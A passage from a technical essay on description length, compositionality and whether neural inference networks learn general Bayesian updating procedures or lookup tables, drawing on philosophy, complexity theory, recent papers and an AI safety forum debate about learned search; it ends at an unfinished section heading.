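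With six-word chunks, every sentence is an idiom whose meaning has nothing to do with its words, and f is a lookup table. But the space doesn't need to be perfectly compositional. If the meaning of a word depends on its neighbour, the code is 20 times as long as in the ideal case but still 30,000 times shorter than the full table.

The ratio C(Z) is less useful for this purpose than its parts, because it depends on how many vectors one collects. With ten million vectors from this example, the sentences take 199 million bits, and C(Z) is about 3 for six-word chunks and 62,000 for two-word chunks. With twenty million, the ratios are about 5 and 125,000, although f is unchanged. There is no value of C(Z) above which an updating rule becomes the shorter code.

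Elmoznino and colleagues also note that smooth, continuous representations score low on compositionality, since discrete parts can only approximate them. The coin's hypothesis space, all θ between 0 and 1 under a uniform prior, is continuous in this way, yet its posterior map fits in 30 characters. So the description-length argument requires a short description but not, strictly, compositionality, since building hypotheses from reusable parts is only one way to keep the description short.

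A newer definition, from Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, measures what appears when parts come together. Suppose that the same 200-bit block of code occurs once in each of two programs. In either program alone, moving the block into a library function saves nothing. In the combined program, one definition of 200 bits and two calls of 20 bits replace 400 bits of code with 240, so the best library now contains a function that neither program's own library had. In general, let m_x be the model part of the best two-part code for an object x, and split x into a and b. The new structure is

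K(m_x | m_a, m_b),

the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole, given the models of the parts. Two unrelated programs score about zero, because their joint library is just both libraries side by side. So do two programs that use the same library already.

On this definition, the directory would score about zero however one divided it. The list of a million expressions would also score about zero if one split it in half, because either half is long enough to justify the grammar, so joining them adds no new structure. New structure would appear at the break-even point, where much shorter stretches of the list are joined and the grammar first saves more bits than it takes to describe. Elmoznino and colleagues describe the same pattern for independent samples from one source, where new structure stops appearing once there are enough samples to determine the source.

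The paper tests the definition by evolving strings of 128 symbols to score highly at several scales, as measured by a compressor that replaces repeated patterns with named rules. These strings had more deeply nested rules but shorter grammars than strings evolved only for the length of their model. This supports the view that compositionality differs from the amount of structure, at least as this compressor measures them. The quantity the definition specifies can't be computed exactly, and the score depends on how one divides the object, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

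### Long lists inside short rules

Many hypothesis spaces combine a directory with a grammar. If we replace the ten operations with 10,000 arbitrary ones, each with a 100-bit definition and no resemblance to the others, there are 10^24 six-step expressions, too many to list. The shortest code has a million bits of definitions and perhaps 150 bits of grammar, so 99.98% of it is a list. It is still an updating rule in the sense that matters here, because it works out its answers.

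Human language seems to be like this. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how many bits an adult speaker of English has learned about the language. Their best guesses, for 40,000 words and idioms, are:

| Kind of knowledge | Bits |
|---|---|
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 |
| Sounds that make up each word | 400,000 |
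| Frequencies of words | 80,000 |
| Phonemes | 750 |
| Syntax | 697 |

Most of this information has no obvious short description. Even if a child were born with all 40,000 concepts and only had to learn which word goes with which concept, the pairing would take 553,809 bits to specify.

The figure for syntax is the least secure. Mollica and Piantadosi took 111 textbook sentences with different structures, counted the ways to divide each into nested pairs of phrases, and added up the bits needed to pick the right one. A program that parses English would probably be longer. But even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, syntax would account for less than 1% of the total. These few bits of grammar still greatly expand what the words can express. The psychologist George Miller long ago estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words.

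In a space like this one, even the shortest possible code would consist almost entirely of individual facts, so the share of a network's weights that stores such facts is weak evidence of whether the network contains an updating rule.

### Giant lookup tables in philosophy

Philosophers were arguing about answer tables well before inference networks existed. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject because its programmers have recorded every sensible conversation of that length. After each remark, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin the same way, picks one at random, and types its next sentence. Block concludes that the machine converses as well as a person but has "the intelligence of a toaster", so whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism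 and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows that it lacks intelligence.

Block considers the objection that such a machine is impossibly large. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10^1500 strings to record. His main reply is that a counterexample to a definition of intelligence only has to be logically possible. He adds that a tree with a single reply to each remark would avoid a lot of duplication. If the questioner types half of the sentences, the tree has 10^750 endings, which is far fewer but still too many to be practical. Block accepts that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

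The description-length argument depends on size, which Block sets aside. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes how other philosophers and computer scientists had already used size to reply to John Searle. In Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and gives perfect replies in Chinese, and Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The critics answered that this is plausible only if you picture the rulebook as a giant table, which couldn't fit in the observable universe, and that a compact program doing the same job would have to contain abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. This is nearly the inference from short code to a general procedure, applied to conversation instead of posteriors.

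Aaronson finds the reply interesting but doesn't commit to it. He himself argues only that a table for any conversation of up to 10^20 bits would be astronomically large but finite, so nobody can claim that computers are incapable of human conversation in principle without addressing the resources required. One could speculate that nothing much better than the table exists, though he sees little hope of proving it. He credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with another possibility, that an efficient program exists but takes exponential resources to find. If that were true of posterior maps, a short code would exist but training would still fail to find it.

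Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, replaces the Chinese in the Chinese Room with arithmetic, so that the books' contents can be specified. A person who can't add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum. Book A lists the answer to every possible question and has 10^200 entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Book B is a pamphlet with a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for adding a digit to a running total, going down a column, and carrying to the next. A partial copy of Book A would be useless, since even 10^20 of its answers would almost never include the one required.

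Books C and D fall between Books A and B. Book D takes the digits in pairs and has a 100 × 100 table. Book C has a device that stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and uses the procedures only to get from two numbers to twenty. Levesque counts Book B as addition in base 10, Book D as addition in base 100 and Book C as addition in base 10^10. On this view, adding differs from looking up because its procedures extend to longer lists with hardly any change, whereas Book A has a fixed number of pages. The size of the table doesn't determine which of the two a book does.

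Levesque concludes that once a table is too big, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart and process them, and that any procedure of this kind amounts to addition. This is convincing for sums, but the argument from size eliminates only Book A, and many different short procedures may remain. Levesque mentions a method of multiplying, discovered in 1962, that is much faster than the one taught in schools and works differently. He counts both as multiplication, but someone who wants to know which algorithm a network contains has to distinguish them.

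### One updater or many formulas

Book B needs almost no extra length to handle longer lists, and neither does the rule of succession, which works for any number of tosses. It is much less clear that a code can handle different kinds of problem with so little added length. A code for several priors and likelihoods could contain a separate formula for each, such as counting with pseudo-counts (numbers added to the observed counts), which solves the coin and the urn. Or it could contain one general updater that takes a description of the prior and likelihood as input.

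Suppose that there are F families of problems, that a specialised formula takes s bits per family, and that describing a family to the general updater takes l bits. The updater itself takes g bits, once. It gives the shorter code when F × s > g + F × l, or

F(s − l) > g.

With s = 300, l = 200 and g = 2,000, the updater saves 100 bits per family, so it shortens the total only if there are more than 20 families. The same arithmetic applies to a library function that replaces a repeated block of code, where g is the length of the function's definition and l is the length of each call.

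The result is very sensitive to l. With s and g as before:

| Bits to describe a family | Families needed |
|---|---|
| 12 | 7 |
| 100 | 11 |
| 200 | 21 |
| 290 | 201 |
| 300 or more | no number is enough |

The case in the last row could occur. The formula (h + 1)/(n + 2) takes 240 bits and contains neither a prior nor a likelihood, so in some languages it may be shorter than a description of the problem it solves. If most families are like that, a general updater never saves enough bits to offset its own length. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about search when they note that simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a search procedure for it.

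At the other extreme, some families have no neat formula, so a specialised code for one of them must contain its own procedure for approximating the integrals. If that procedure is a copy of the general one, then s = l + g, and sharing one copy saves bits as soon as there are two families.

Some families may have a shorter formula and others a shorter description, and then the shortest code may be a mixture. Once the code includes the updater, it uses whichever is shorter for each family. The updater is worth including if the savings s − l, summed over only the families where they are positive, exceed g. The code would keep its formula for the coin and use the general procedure elsewhere.

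Partial generalisation often takes the fewest bits as a first step. For coins with different pseudo-counts, the function `lambda s,a,b:(sum(s)+a)/(len(s)+a+b)` takes 288 bits, and each coin adds two numbers of 16 bits. With only two coins, the shared function and its numbers already take fewer bits than two separate formulas (352 against 480), but the function only works for coins. A network that handles new pseudo-counts correctly may have learned only this rule.

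The description of a family is short when the family combines parts that the updater already contains, but long when it brings a new likelihood. Grosse, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2012), in *Exploiting compositionality to explore a large space of model structures*, built a system that shows how much can be built from existing parts. It analyses tables of data, such as the votes of US senators, with models generated by a small grammar. The simplest model, G, treats every entry as independent noise. One rule replaces G with MG + G, where M assigns each row to a cluster, the first G gives the cluster centres, and the second G gives the variation within clusters. Other rules introduce binary features, a few underlying dimensions, or variation over time, and the system can apply any rule again to the parts of a model.

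Three steps of this grammar generate 2,496 models, so 12 bits are enough to identify one. The main rules have their own inference algorithms. The system applies these to the data, then to the component tables, and finally adjusts the whole model with a generic sampling procedure. If each model needed a separate 10,000-bit program, the programs would total about 25 million bits, so the shared code would be shorter if it took less than about 3 megabytes. The same code handled image patches, motion capture, answers from the game of 20 Questions and Senate votes. On synthetic data, the system usually found the correct structure, but it chose simpler models when the data were very noisy.

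*Neurally-Guided Structure Inference* (2019) adds neural networks to a scheme of this kind. A network predicts which rule to apply next, an algorithm written by experts applies it, and the process repeats on the resulting parts, so the network only has to choose among the available rules rather than an unlimited number of structures. In both systems, though, people wrote the grammar and the recursion. The systems show that a compact shared updater exists for thousands of families, but not whether training would discover one.

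### How firm the thresholds are

None of these break-even points is exact, first because they depend on the choice of language. A language with built-in sampling routines might shorten the 4,000-bit description of the urns to 500 bits, which would lower the break-even point from 36 urns to 5. A more primitive language might need 20,000 bits, which would raise it to 179. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls description length an intrinsic attribute of an object, but this holds only up to a constant, and here the constant can be as large as the lengths being compared. Elmoznino and colleagues leave out such constants in their 2026 paper and assume that the differences of interest are large enough to outweigh them. That assumption is reasonable for a million expressions and a 1,000-bit grammar, but not for 20 families and a 2,000-bit updater.

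The break-even point also depends on the precision of the stored probabilities. With 8 bits per probability instead of 16, an urn takes 56 bits and the break-even point doubles to 72 urns. A common rule of thumb in minimum description length is to store each parameter to ½ log₂ n bits, because n observations aren't enough to distinguish much finer values. For 128 draws this is 3.5 bits per probability, or about 25 per urn, and the break-even point rises to 164. With unlimited precision, any list of arbitrary real numbers would be infinitely long and the comparison would be trivial. Elmoznino and colleagues have to round their continuous vectors to a finite precision for the same reason.

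A better encoding of the list has a similar effect. Each two-ball urn can be identified by its two colours, at 3 bits per colour, instead of by seven probabilities. The 36 urns then take 216 bits plus a short decoder, which makes the list shorter than the 4,000-bit program. With ten balls, the same method takes 30 bits per urn and 583,440 bits in total, so the program is much shorter than the list under either encoding.

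The number of cases or families is the least definite quantity, as it was in Hubinger and colleagues' model of search. In their example, one environment always has the same broad features but random details, while another has two broad categories with little variation within each, and it is unclear which is more diverse. They suggest varying the diversity at one level while holding the others fixed. That works in a controlled experiment, but a mixed collection of data has no labelled levels.

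The same problem affects F. A thousand coins with different pseudo-counts are a thousand families if each has its own formula, or one family with two adjustable numbers. The data easily pass the threshold of 20 families under the first description but fall far short under the second. Comparing the lengths of the complete codes settles the question. A thousand separate formulas take 240,000 bits, while the shared pseudo-count function takes 32,288, with 288 for the function itself and 32,000 for its numbers. A general updater would have to store much the same numbers, and its own code would be longer than 288 bits, so a thousand coins give it no advantage over the pseudo-count function.

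## What limits on running time and network depth do to the argument

A very short program can take far too long to run. Suppose a machine has 40 hidden switches and each hypothesis is one setting of all 40, which gives 2^40 hypotheses, or about 1.1 trillion. If short formulas give the prior and the likelihood, the updating rule can be a loop that multiplies each setting's prior by its likelihood and adds up the results. A thousand bits might be enough for this program. But at a billion settings a second, it takes 18 minutes to compute one posterior and would take more than 220 years to process 6.4 million datasets, the number of training sequences in the urn experiment. With 80 switches, only one number in the program changes, but computing a single posterior takes 38 million years.

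This loop has a very short description, but no network could run it. The argument therefore requires a program that is both short and fast, and whether one exists depends on how the parts of the hypotheses are connected.

### Chains and dense connections

Suppose that the switches form a chain, in which each switch depends directly only on the one before it, and that the data consist of one noisy reading y of each switch. Let f_i(x) be the total weight, prior times likelihood, of all settings of the first i switches that leave switch i in state x. The totals for the next switch are then

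f_{i+1}(x′) = p(y_{i+1} | x′) × [f_i(0) p(x′ | 0) + f_i(1) p(x′ | 1)].

The program carries only two numbers from each switch to the next. At the end, f_40(1) / (f_40(0) + f_40(1)) is the posterior probability that the last switch is on. The calculation takes 236 multiplications, 79 additions and the final division, and gives exactly the same answer as the loop over a trillion settings. The program is a little longer than the loop, but still short. The same method, called message passing, works whenever the connections branch without closing a circle, and its running time is proportional to the size of the network (Gao, 2012, *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference*).

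The shortcut fails if every switch depends directly on every other, because summing over one switch leaves a table over the other 39, with 2^39 entries. A network's treewidth measures how large these tables must get. To define it, suppose we remove the switches one at a time, each time counting the switches still connected to the removed one and then connecting those to each other. The largest count depends on the order of removal, and the treewidth is the smallest value it can take. It is 1 for a chain, 5 for a grid of 5 by 8 switches, and 39 when every switch is connected to every other. For n switches and treewidth w, exact inference takes roughly n × 2^(w+1) steps, which is only about 2,560 for the grid.

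All known exact inference algorithms take time exponential in the treewidth, according to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014), and networks with very high treewidth are usually the hardest for approximate methods too. However, *Exact and approximate inference in graphical models* (2015), a tutorial, recommends estimating the treewidth before giving up on exact inference, and lists many seemingly intractable problems whose treewidth turned out to be low.

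### What the hardness results imply

A Bayesian network is a set of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend only on the variables that point to it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. For example, a network can represent 40 fair switches and a logical formula about them, with one variable that is true exactly when the formula holds. The probability that this variable is true is the number of switch settings that satisfy the formula, divided by 2^40. Any program that can compute this probability for every formula can also determine whether a formula has a solution, which is the standard NP-hard problem.

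Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard as well. Suppose a program could estimate any conditional probability to within 0.49. We could use it to estimate the probability that the first switch is on, given that the formula holds. If the switch is on in every solution, the estimate is above one half, and if it is off in every solution, the estimate is below one half. Rounding the estimate therefore gives a state that occurs in at least one solution, if any exist. We then fix the switch in that state and repeat the process for the next one. After 40 estimates, we have either a solution or proof that none exists.

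Simplifying the formulas doesn't help much. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) proves that counting solutions is intractable even for Horn formulas, a restricted kind for which a program can check in linear time whether any solution exists. For most of the restricted kinds Roth considered, even estimating the count is intractable. Practitioners often relax the counting problem further, but *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* shows that several of these relaxations offer no theoretical gain. Sampling is a partial exception. There may be models whose posteriors a program can sample efficiently without being able to calculate the probabilities, as a Princeton research group notes in its post *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. This is little help to an inference network trained on log loss, because it has to output probabilities.

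These theorems concern the worst case. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) states that, if P and NP differ, "for any algorithm there are some structures" on which it takes more than polynomial time. The theorems don't show that the networks behind real data are among these structures. They also don't rule out a fast rule for one family of problems, and an inference network only needs rules for the families it trains on. Even a densely connected network is easy if the data reveal nearly every switch, because the loop then has few settings left to try.

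Gao studied networks with randomly placed connections and found that, as connections are added, treewidth stops being low while the networks are still quite sparse. If real problems resembled random networks, most large ones would be hard. But *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* gives evidence that models restricted to low treewidth fit real datasets nearly as well as unrestricted ones. The connections in real data may therefore be far from random, though this evidence comes from tables of data, not from text.

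Some problems seem to be hard in nearly every case. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a problem of this kind. They took random rows of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, and applied four rounds of Rule 30, which updates each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The transformer saw the starting row with h cells hidden and had to predict the result. It reached the lowest possible loss, but the computation this took grew exponentially with h. One would expect this growth if the network learned to try all 2^h ways to fill in the hidden cells and drop those that conflicted with the output so far. Finzi and colleagues inferred this strategy from the loss, so the evidence for it is only indirect.

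### Time-bounded description length

The remedy is to count only programs that are fast enough. Finzi and colleagues define a model with time limit T as a program that outputs the probability of any string of n bits within T(n) steps, and can also draw samples within that time. Among all such programs P, they choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X with its help. This is the two-part code with a time limit. They call the length of the winning program *epiplexity*. In a conditional version, the program receives an input and outputs probabilities for the answer, which suits a posterior map, because the dataset is the input. The time-bounded description length of a posterior map is then the length of the shortest program that returns every answer within T steps.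 Finzi and colleagues' definition is more permissive, since a program may answer inexactly if the bits it saves are worth more than the accuracy it loses.

Raising the limit can only shorten the total code or leave it as it was. The program part can move in either direction.

Without a time limit, an updating rule never needs more than the prior, the likelihood and a fixed inference procedure of length c, because the procedure can try every hypothesis. With a limit, c is no longer a constant, because the program may need tricks that work only for one family of problems. Finzi and colleagues suspect that there is no general bound on how much longer the best predictor can be than the program that generated the data, even if the predictor has more time. In another of their experiments, a random process generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of transition probabilities, and a transformer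 received the table with some entries missing. Its final loss matched that of a predictor that uses the available entries and estimates the others from the sequence. The network therefore had to learn an estimation procedure that the generating program doesn't contain.

Limits on running time and network depth weaken the case for a single general updater. Without them, its length g is counted only once, so the updater shortens the total description if there are enough families. But if a fast method for one family is useless for the next, part of g is counted again for every family, and the total may never get shorter.

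A time limit can also make storing results worthwhile. In a variant of the 40-switch example, the data bear directly on only 20 switches. The other 20 are background causes, whose dense connections to the first 20 follow a simple formula. A dataset consists of three yes-or-no tests of each of the first 20 switches. If the order of the tests is irrelevant, there are 4^20 = 2^40 possible datasets. For each setting of the tested switches, a program has to sum over all the background causes. These sums are the same for every dataset, so the program can either recompute them for each dataset or store them at 16 bits each.

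| Code | Bits | Steps per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loop over all 2^40 settings | 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| Stored sums for the tested switches | 1.7 × 10^7 | 1.0 × 10^6 |
| Answer table | 1.8 × 10^13 | 1 |

If the limit is a billion steps, and nobody finds a cleverer program, the code with stored sums is the shortest that is fast enough. Nearly all of it is a list of hypotheses, with a stored prior probability for each of 2^20 settings. It still computes its answers, and it remains correct after a fourth test of each switch, which the answer table doesn't cover. But a change among the background causes would make all the stored sums wrong, whereas the loop would need one new line.

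Other splits between storage and computation are possible, and a lower limit favours more storage. The choice is therefore among mixtures, and the argument from length can't say in advance which mixture wins. Amortized inference makes a similar trade, because it does most of its computation in training. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, report that accuracy degrades when the process that generates the data departs from the one used in training, which is how a code full of precomputed sums would behave. (A network with a general procedure but a fixed prior would degrade too, so this doesn't settle what such networks contain.)

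Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a row of cells after many rounds of Rule 54, a simple rule that produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. One kind of model predicted the final state directly, while a "looped" model wrote out each intermediate state by applying the rule repeatedly. With little computation, the direct model did better, and its estimated program length grew as computation increased. Finzi and colleagues think it was learning shortcuts, such as which patterns exist and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the looped model did better, and both the program length and the total code length dropped suddenly. A learner with too little computation therefore ended up with a longer program than the rule that produced its data. They call this situation uncommon, because a brute-force solution, like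 computing every step here, is rarely within reach. For natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure.

### Loops in a network of fixed depth

A computer program stores the body of a loop once, however often the loop runs. An ordinary feedforward network uses each weight once per input, so every repetition needs its own weights. Suppose one step along the chain of switches takes 10,000 weights at 16 bits each. Thirty-nine steps then take 6.24 million bits, while a network that reuses its weights needs 160,000 bits.

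In principle, identical copies of a block add almost nothing to a description length, because a code can specify the block once, along with the number of copies. But ordinary training doesn't keep the copies identical. Gradient descent adjusts each block separately, so it has to find the same step in 39 places. The short description may therefore exist even though training has no tendency to find it.

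Recurrent networks avoid the problem by passing their state through the same weights repeatedly. Transformers are an intermediate case because they apply the same weights to every token, but in parallel, so no result goes through the same layer twice within one pass. A transformer can still repeat a step by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, as Finzi and colleagues' looped model did.

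Depth also limits how many steps can follow one another. A network with 30 layers has no room for 39 successive steps. But it can sum over a chain in fewer steps by combining neighbouring links in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Each link is a table of four numbers, and this method reduces 39 links to one table in six rounds. The network has to be wider but much less deep. The coin example needs hardly any looping, because a single layer can average over all the tosses at once. A depth limit therefore excludes fewer procedures than the loops in ordinary programs suggest.

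Storing more in a network makes it slower to run. Finzi and colleagues use the standard estimate that a network with N weights performs about 2N operations for each token it processes. An answer table with 2^40 rows, stored at one weight per row, would therefore take 2.2 trillion operations per token. Looking up a row in a computer's memory takes one step, but in such a network the table is as slow as the loop over all hypotheses. The stored sums would take about two million operations. The slowdown is smaller in networks that use only a fraction of their weights for each input.

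### Li and Yang's bounds on network size

In *Learning to Infer*, Li and Yang (2026) work out how much a network needs for a broad class of statistical problems. Training works as it did for the coin, with n independent observations of d_X numbers each, but the network outputs an estimate of θ instead of a prediction. The penalty is the squared error, so the ideal output is the posterior mean.

A network could treat the whole dataset as one long list of n × d_X numbers. The general theorems about approximating arbitrary functions of that many inputs allow the number of weights to grow like

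ε^(−O(n × d_X)),

where ε is the permitted error. If ε is 0.1 and the constant hidden in the O is one, 20 single-number observations call for 10^20 weights, and 100 observations for 10^100. Li and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". It is the answer table's exponential growth in another form, and it comes from allowing for every possible function. It doesn't prove that a plain network needs so many weights for a posterior mean.

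Their own architecture exploits two facts about independent observations, that their order is irrelevant and that many statistical calculations consist of averages. It builds on Deep Sets, in which one small network, the encoder, processes each observation separately. The architecture averages the results, and a second small network, the decoder, turns the average into an answer. (Shreshtth and colleagues explain that theorists often prefer a sum to an average because it preserves the number of observations. The coin shows why this matters, since (h + 1)/(n + 2) depends on n as well as on the fraction of heads.) For most models, no fixed set of averages contains all the information in the data, so Li and Yang let the network return to the observations with its current estimate z in hand:

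u = (1/n) Σ φ(X_i, z), then z_new = z + ρ(u, z).

The encoder φ can now compute different features of each observation depending on z, and the decoder ρ turns the average into a correction. Because the network reuses the same φ and ρ in every round, more observations or rounds add no weights as long as φ and ρ stay the same size.

The proof constructs such a network explicitly. The network first computes a rough estimate from simple averages and then makes one correction, known as Fisher scoring. For each observation, it computes the direction in which changing θ would make that observation more probable. It averages these directions and scales the result according to how precisely the data determine θ. A classical theorem guarantees that, for large n, one such correction brings the estimate as close as needed to the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the data most probable. For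 a smooth prior, the posterior mean is also very close to this value. The network only has to represent functions of one observation and the current estimate, not a function of the whole dataset.

If θ consists of d numbers and r measures how smooth the likelihood is, the network needs at most about ε^(−κ) weights, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, with κ = (d_X + d)/r. The sample size has gone from the exponent. It comes back in a milder way, because more data allow a more precise estimate, and the network's own error has to shrink faster than 1/√n to keep up. This leads to the following bounds:

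| Condition on the likelihood | Weights | Training datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | n^(κ/2) (log n)^(κ+1) | n^(κ/2+1) (log n)^(κ+4) |
| Analytic | (log n)^(d_X+d+1) | n (log n)^(d_X+d+5) |

Analytic functions, which a power series reproduces around every point, are much easier to approximate. The analytic case also needs a similar condition on the map from averages back to parameters. Polynomial growth can still be steep. With six numbers per observation, five parameters and r = 2, going from 250 to 8,000 observations multiplies the bound on the weights by about 330,000 in the smooth case and 350 in the analytic case.

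These are upper bounds, and the networks in Li and Yang's experiments, which estimated five coefficients in linear and logistic regression, were far smaller than the formulas might suggest, with 10,000 to 100,000 weights. In logistic regression with 250 observations, the largest network had an average squared error 32% lower than maximum likelihood, probably because it had learned to use the prior. With 8,000 observations, the network's squared distance from the maximum likelihood estimate, relative to that estimate's own error, fell from 2.12 after one round of correction to 0.54 after three. For the same total number of weights, networks that shared weights across rounds came closer to maximum likelihood in large samples than networks with separate weights for each round. Li and Yang attribute this to the wider blocks that sharing allows.

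This partly supports the description-length argument. It shows that short and fast rules exist for a large class of problems, and that a network can contain one without growing exponentially with the data. But the averaging and the repetition were built into the architecture, so the experiments can't show that an ordinary network would discover them. The bounds for trained networks assume that training gets close to the lowest achievable loss, which Li and Yang don't prove for gradient descent. They also say that a trained network need not follow the procedure in their proof.

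The biggest restriction is that the models are parametric and, for the bounds above, of fixed dimension. The family of distributions is chosen in advance with a fixed number of unknowns, and more data only means more observations from that family. The dimension d appears in the exponents of the bounds and may also affect their constants. This setting roughly covers the coin and the urn but excludes problems in which the number of unknowns grows with the data. Li and Yang allow such growth only in variable selection, where they cap the number of variables that influence the outcome. They leave dependent observations to future work, which excludes text, where every word depends on those before it. They also leave full posterior distributions to future work, although the network can output the probabilities of a fixed set of competing models.

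Enumeration again makes the network large when hypotheses are combinations of parts. In variable selection, the network must find which of p variables influence an outcome. The theorem's construction estimates a separate set of coefficients for every candidate set of variables. With at most three active variables, there are 175 candidate sets for p = 10 and 166,750 for p = 100. Without a cap on the number of active variables, p = 40 would give 2^40 sets. The part of the network that handles each set grows slowly with n, but the total size also depends on the number of sets. The construction therefore lists the hypotheses and attaches a compact formula to each. A smaller network may exist, but this theorem doesn't provide one.

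### The forum dispute over speed and simplicity

AI safety researchers have argued about the same trade-off for search. One critic of the compression argument observed on a forum that people have a reason to write short programs, because a programmer's time costs more than a computer's, while gradient descent works under different constraints. The critic gave the example of training the parameters of a parallel computation to perform as well as possible with at most 50 successive steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Operations used to compare candidates can't also be used to run a better policy directly, so the critic expected training to produce something like a diffuse bundle of rules of thumb.

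Some respondents accepted the limits on running time and depth but not the conclusion. They argued that a network could learn which candidates are worth trying and so search much more efficiently. The critic agreed that search is a matter of degree, but thought that a few steps of gradient descent inside a network would hardly count as search.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as search. One commenter defined a general search process as anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution, and considered trying out candidates merely an inefficient way to do it. The critic replied that some methods for solving equations go straight to the answer without evaluating any candidates, and that it would be strange to call them search. The broader notion is the useful one for Bayesian updating, because the calculation for the chain of switches never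 evaluates a complete hypothesis, yet works for any chain, any readings and any prior of that form. A limit on computation rules out looping over a trillion settings but not this procedure. The critic's expectation is more plausible for densely connected problems, where no fast general method is known and a collection of special tricks may be the best that fits within the limit.

Another reply argued that the pull toward simplicity arises instead because simple behaviours correspond to more settings of a network's weights, so training from a random starting point is more likely to end up with one, however much computation it requires. The critic replied that this idea needs further assumptions about the models and their behaviours, and gave the counterexample of a model consisting of a single large matrix. Nearly all random matrices are invertible and have no description shorter than the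 matrix itself, so the pull toward simplicity would be negligible in such a model.

A separate forum post argued that learning procedures could survive even if training selected for speed alone. If each task is to classify an image given some training examples, the fastest way to handle all the tasks might be to learn from the examples. A reader objected that the fastest program would simply contain the results of the learning. Without any reward for simplicity, a giant lookup table is an alternative to a general procedure, and where nothing is random, the table only has to cover the situations that actually come up. The author replied that the post measured speed by circuit size, and that a giant table needs a very large circuit. The reader granted that a table can't handle an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected excellent rules of thumb to beat learning.

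By this measure, a limit on running time disfavors giant tables as well as slow loops, but it doesn't determine whether one general procedure or many special ones would replace them.

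## Code lengths measured and compared with what transformers learn

The memorizing and generalizing predictors give different answers, unlike the codes in the break-even comparisons so far. The memorizing predictor has the longer code, but it encodes each training sequence in fewer bits.

Suppose that training supplies N sequences, spread evenly over D tasks. Listing a task takes b bits, and the rule behind the generalizing predictor takes r bits in total. If the two predictors need L_M and L_G bits for an average sequence, the two-part codes have these lengths:

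list: D × b + N × L_M

rule: r + N × L_G

Write δ for L_G − L_M, the bits that the list saves per sequence. The list gives the shorter total when N × δ > D × b − r. Dividing by D, and dropping r/D because it is tiny when there are many tasks, leaves

(N/D) × δ > b.

Listing a task therefore shortens the total code when the number of sequences drawn from it, times the bits saved on each, exceeds the bits needed to list it. This condition depends on the number of tasks only through δ. If a training set grows from a hundred tasks to a million and keeps a thousand sequences for each, the list becomes ten thousand times longer, but the total savings grow nearly as much.

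When two codes give the same answers, δ is zero and only D × b and r remain. That was the case when 36 urns were enough to justify a short description.

### The urns, counted in bits

In the urn task, encoding 128 draws of eight kinds of ball takes 317.2 bits on average for someone who knows the urn's proportions. With the add-one formula, (n_i + 1)/(n + 8), it takes 330.5 bits, so having to learn the proportions from the draws adds 13.3 bits.

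A classical approximation gives nearly the same figure, 12.8 bits. It adds a constant to the usual ½ log₂ n bits per free proportion. For an urn, the ½ log₂ n terms total 24.5 bits, and the constant for uniformly chosen urns is −11.7 bits. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) apply this approximation to the same task in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*.

The memorizing predictor doesn't have to learn proportions, only which urn the balls come from. With 256 urns, that takes at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits, so it saves at least 5.3 bits per sequence. Listing an urn takes 112 bits, so the list should save more bits than it takes after about 112/5.3 ≈ 21 sequences per urn. A run of 100,000 steps with 64 sequences each supplies 25,000 per urn.

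| Urns | Bits saved per sequence | Sequences per urn to break even | Sequences per urn in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.3 | 10 | 1,600,000 |
| 16 | 9.3 | 12 | 400,000 |
| 64 | 7.3 | 15 | 100,000 |
| 256 | 5.3 | 21 | 25,000 |
| 1,024 | 3.3 | 34 | 6,250 |
| 4,096 | 1.3 | 85 | 1,563 |

The savings in the table are lower bounds, which matters mainly in the last rows. With 4,096 urns, 128 draws often leave several urns plausible, so the memorizing predictor uses fewer than 12 bits to tell them apart. Storing each proportion at 16 bits also favours the rule. A code that learns each urn's proportions from its sequences, instead of stating them in advance, breaks even at about four sequences per urn when there are 256 urns.

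By this count, a network trained on 256 urns should switch to the list after about 84 steps, and one trained on 4,096 urns after about 5,400, but real transformers take far longer.

### A trade-off fitted to trained transformers

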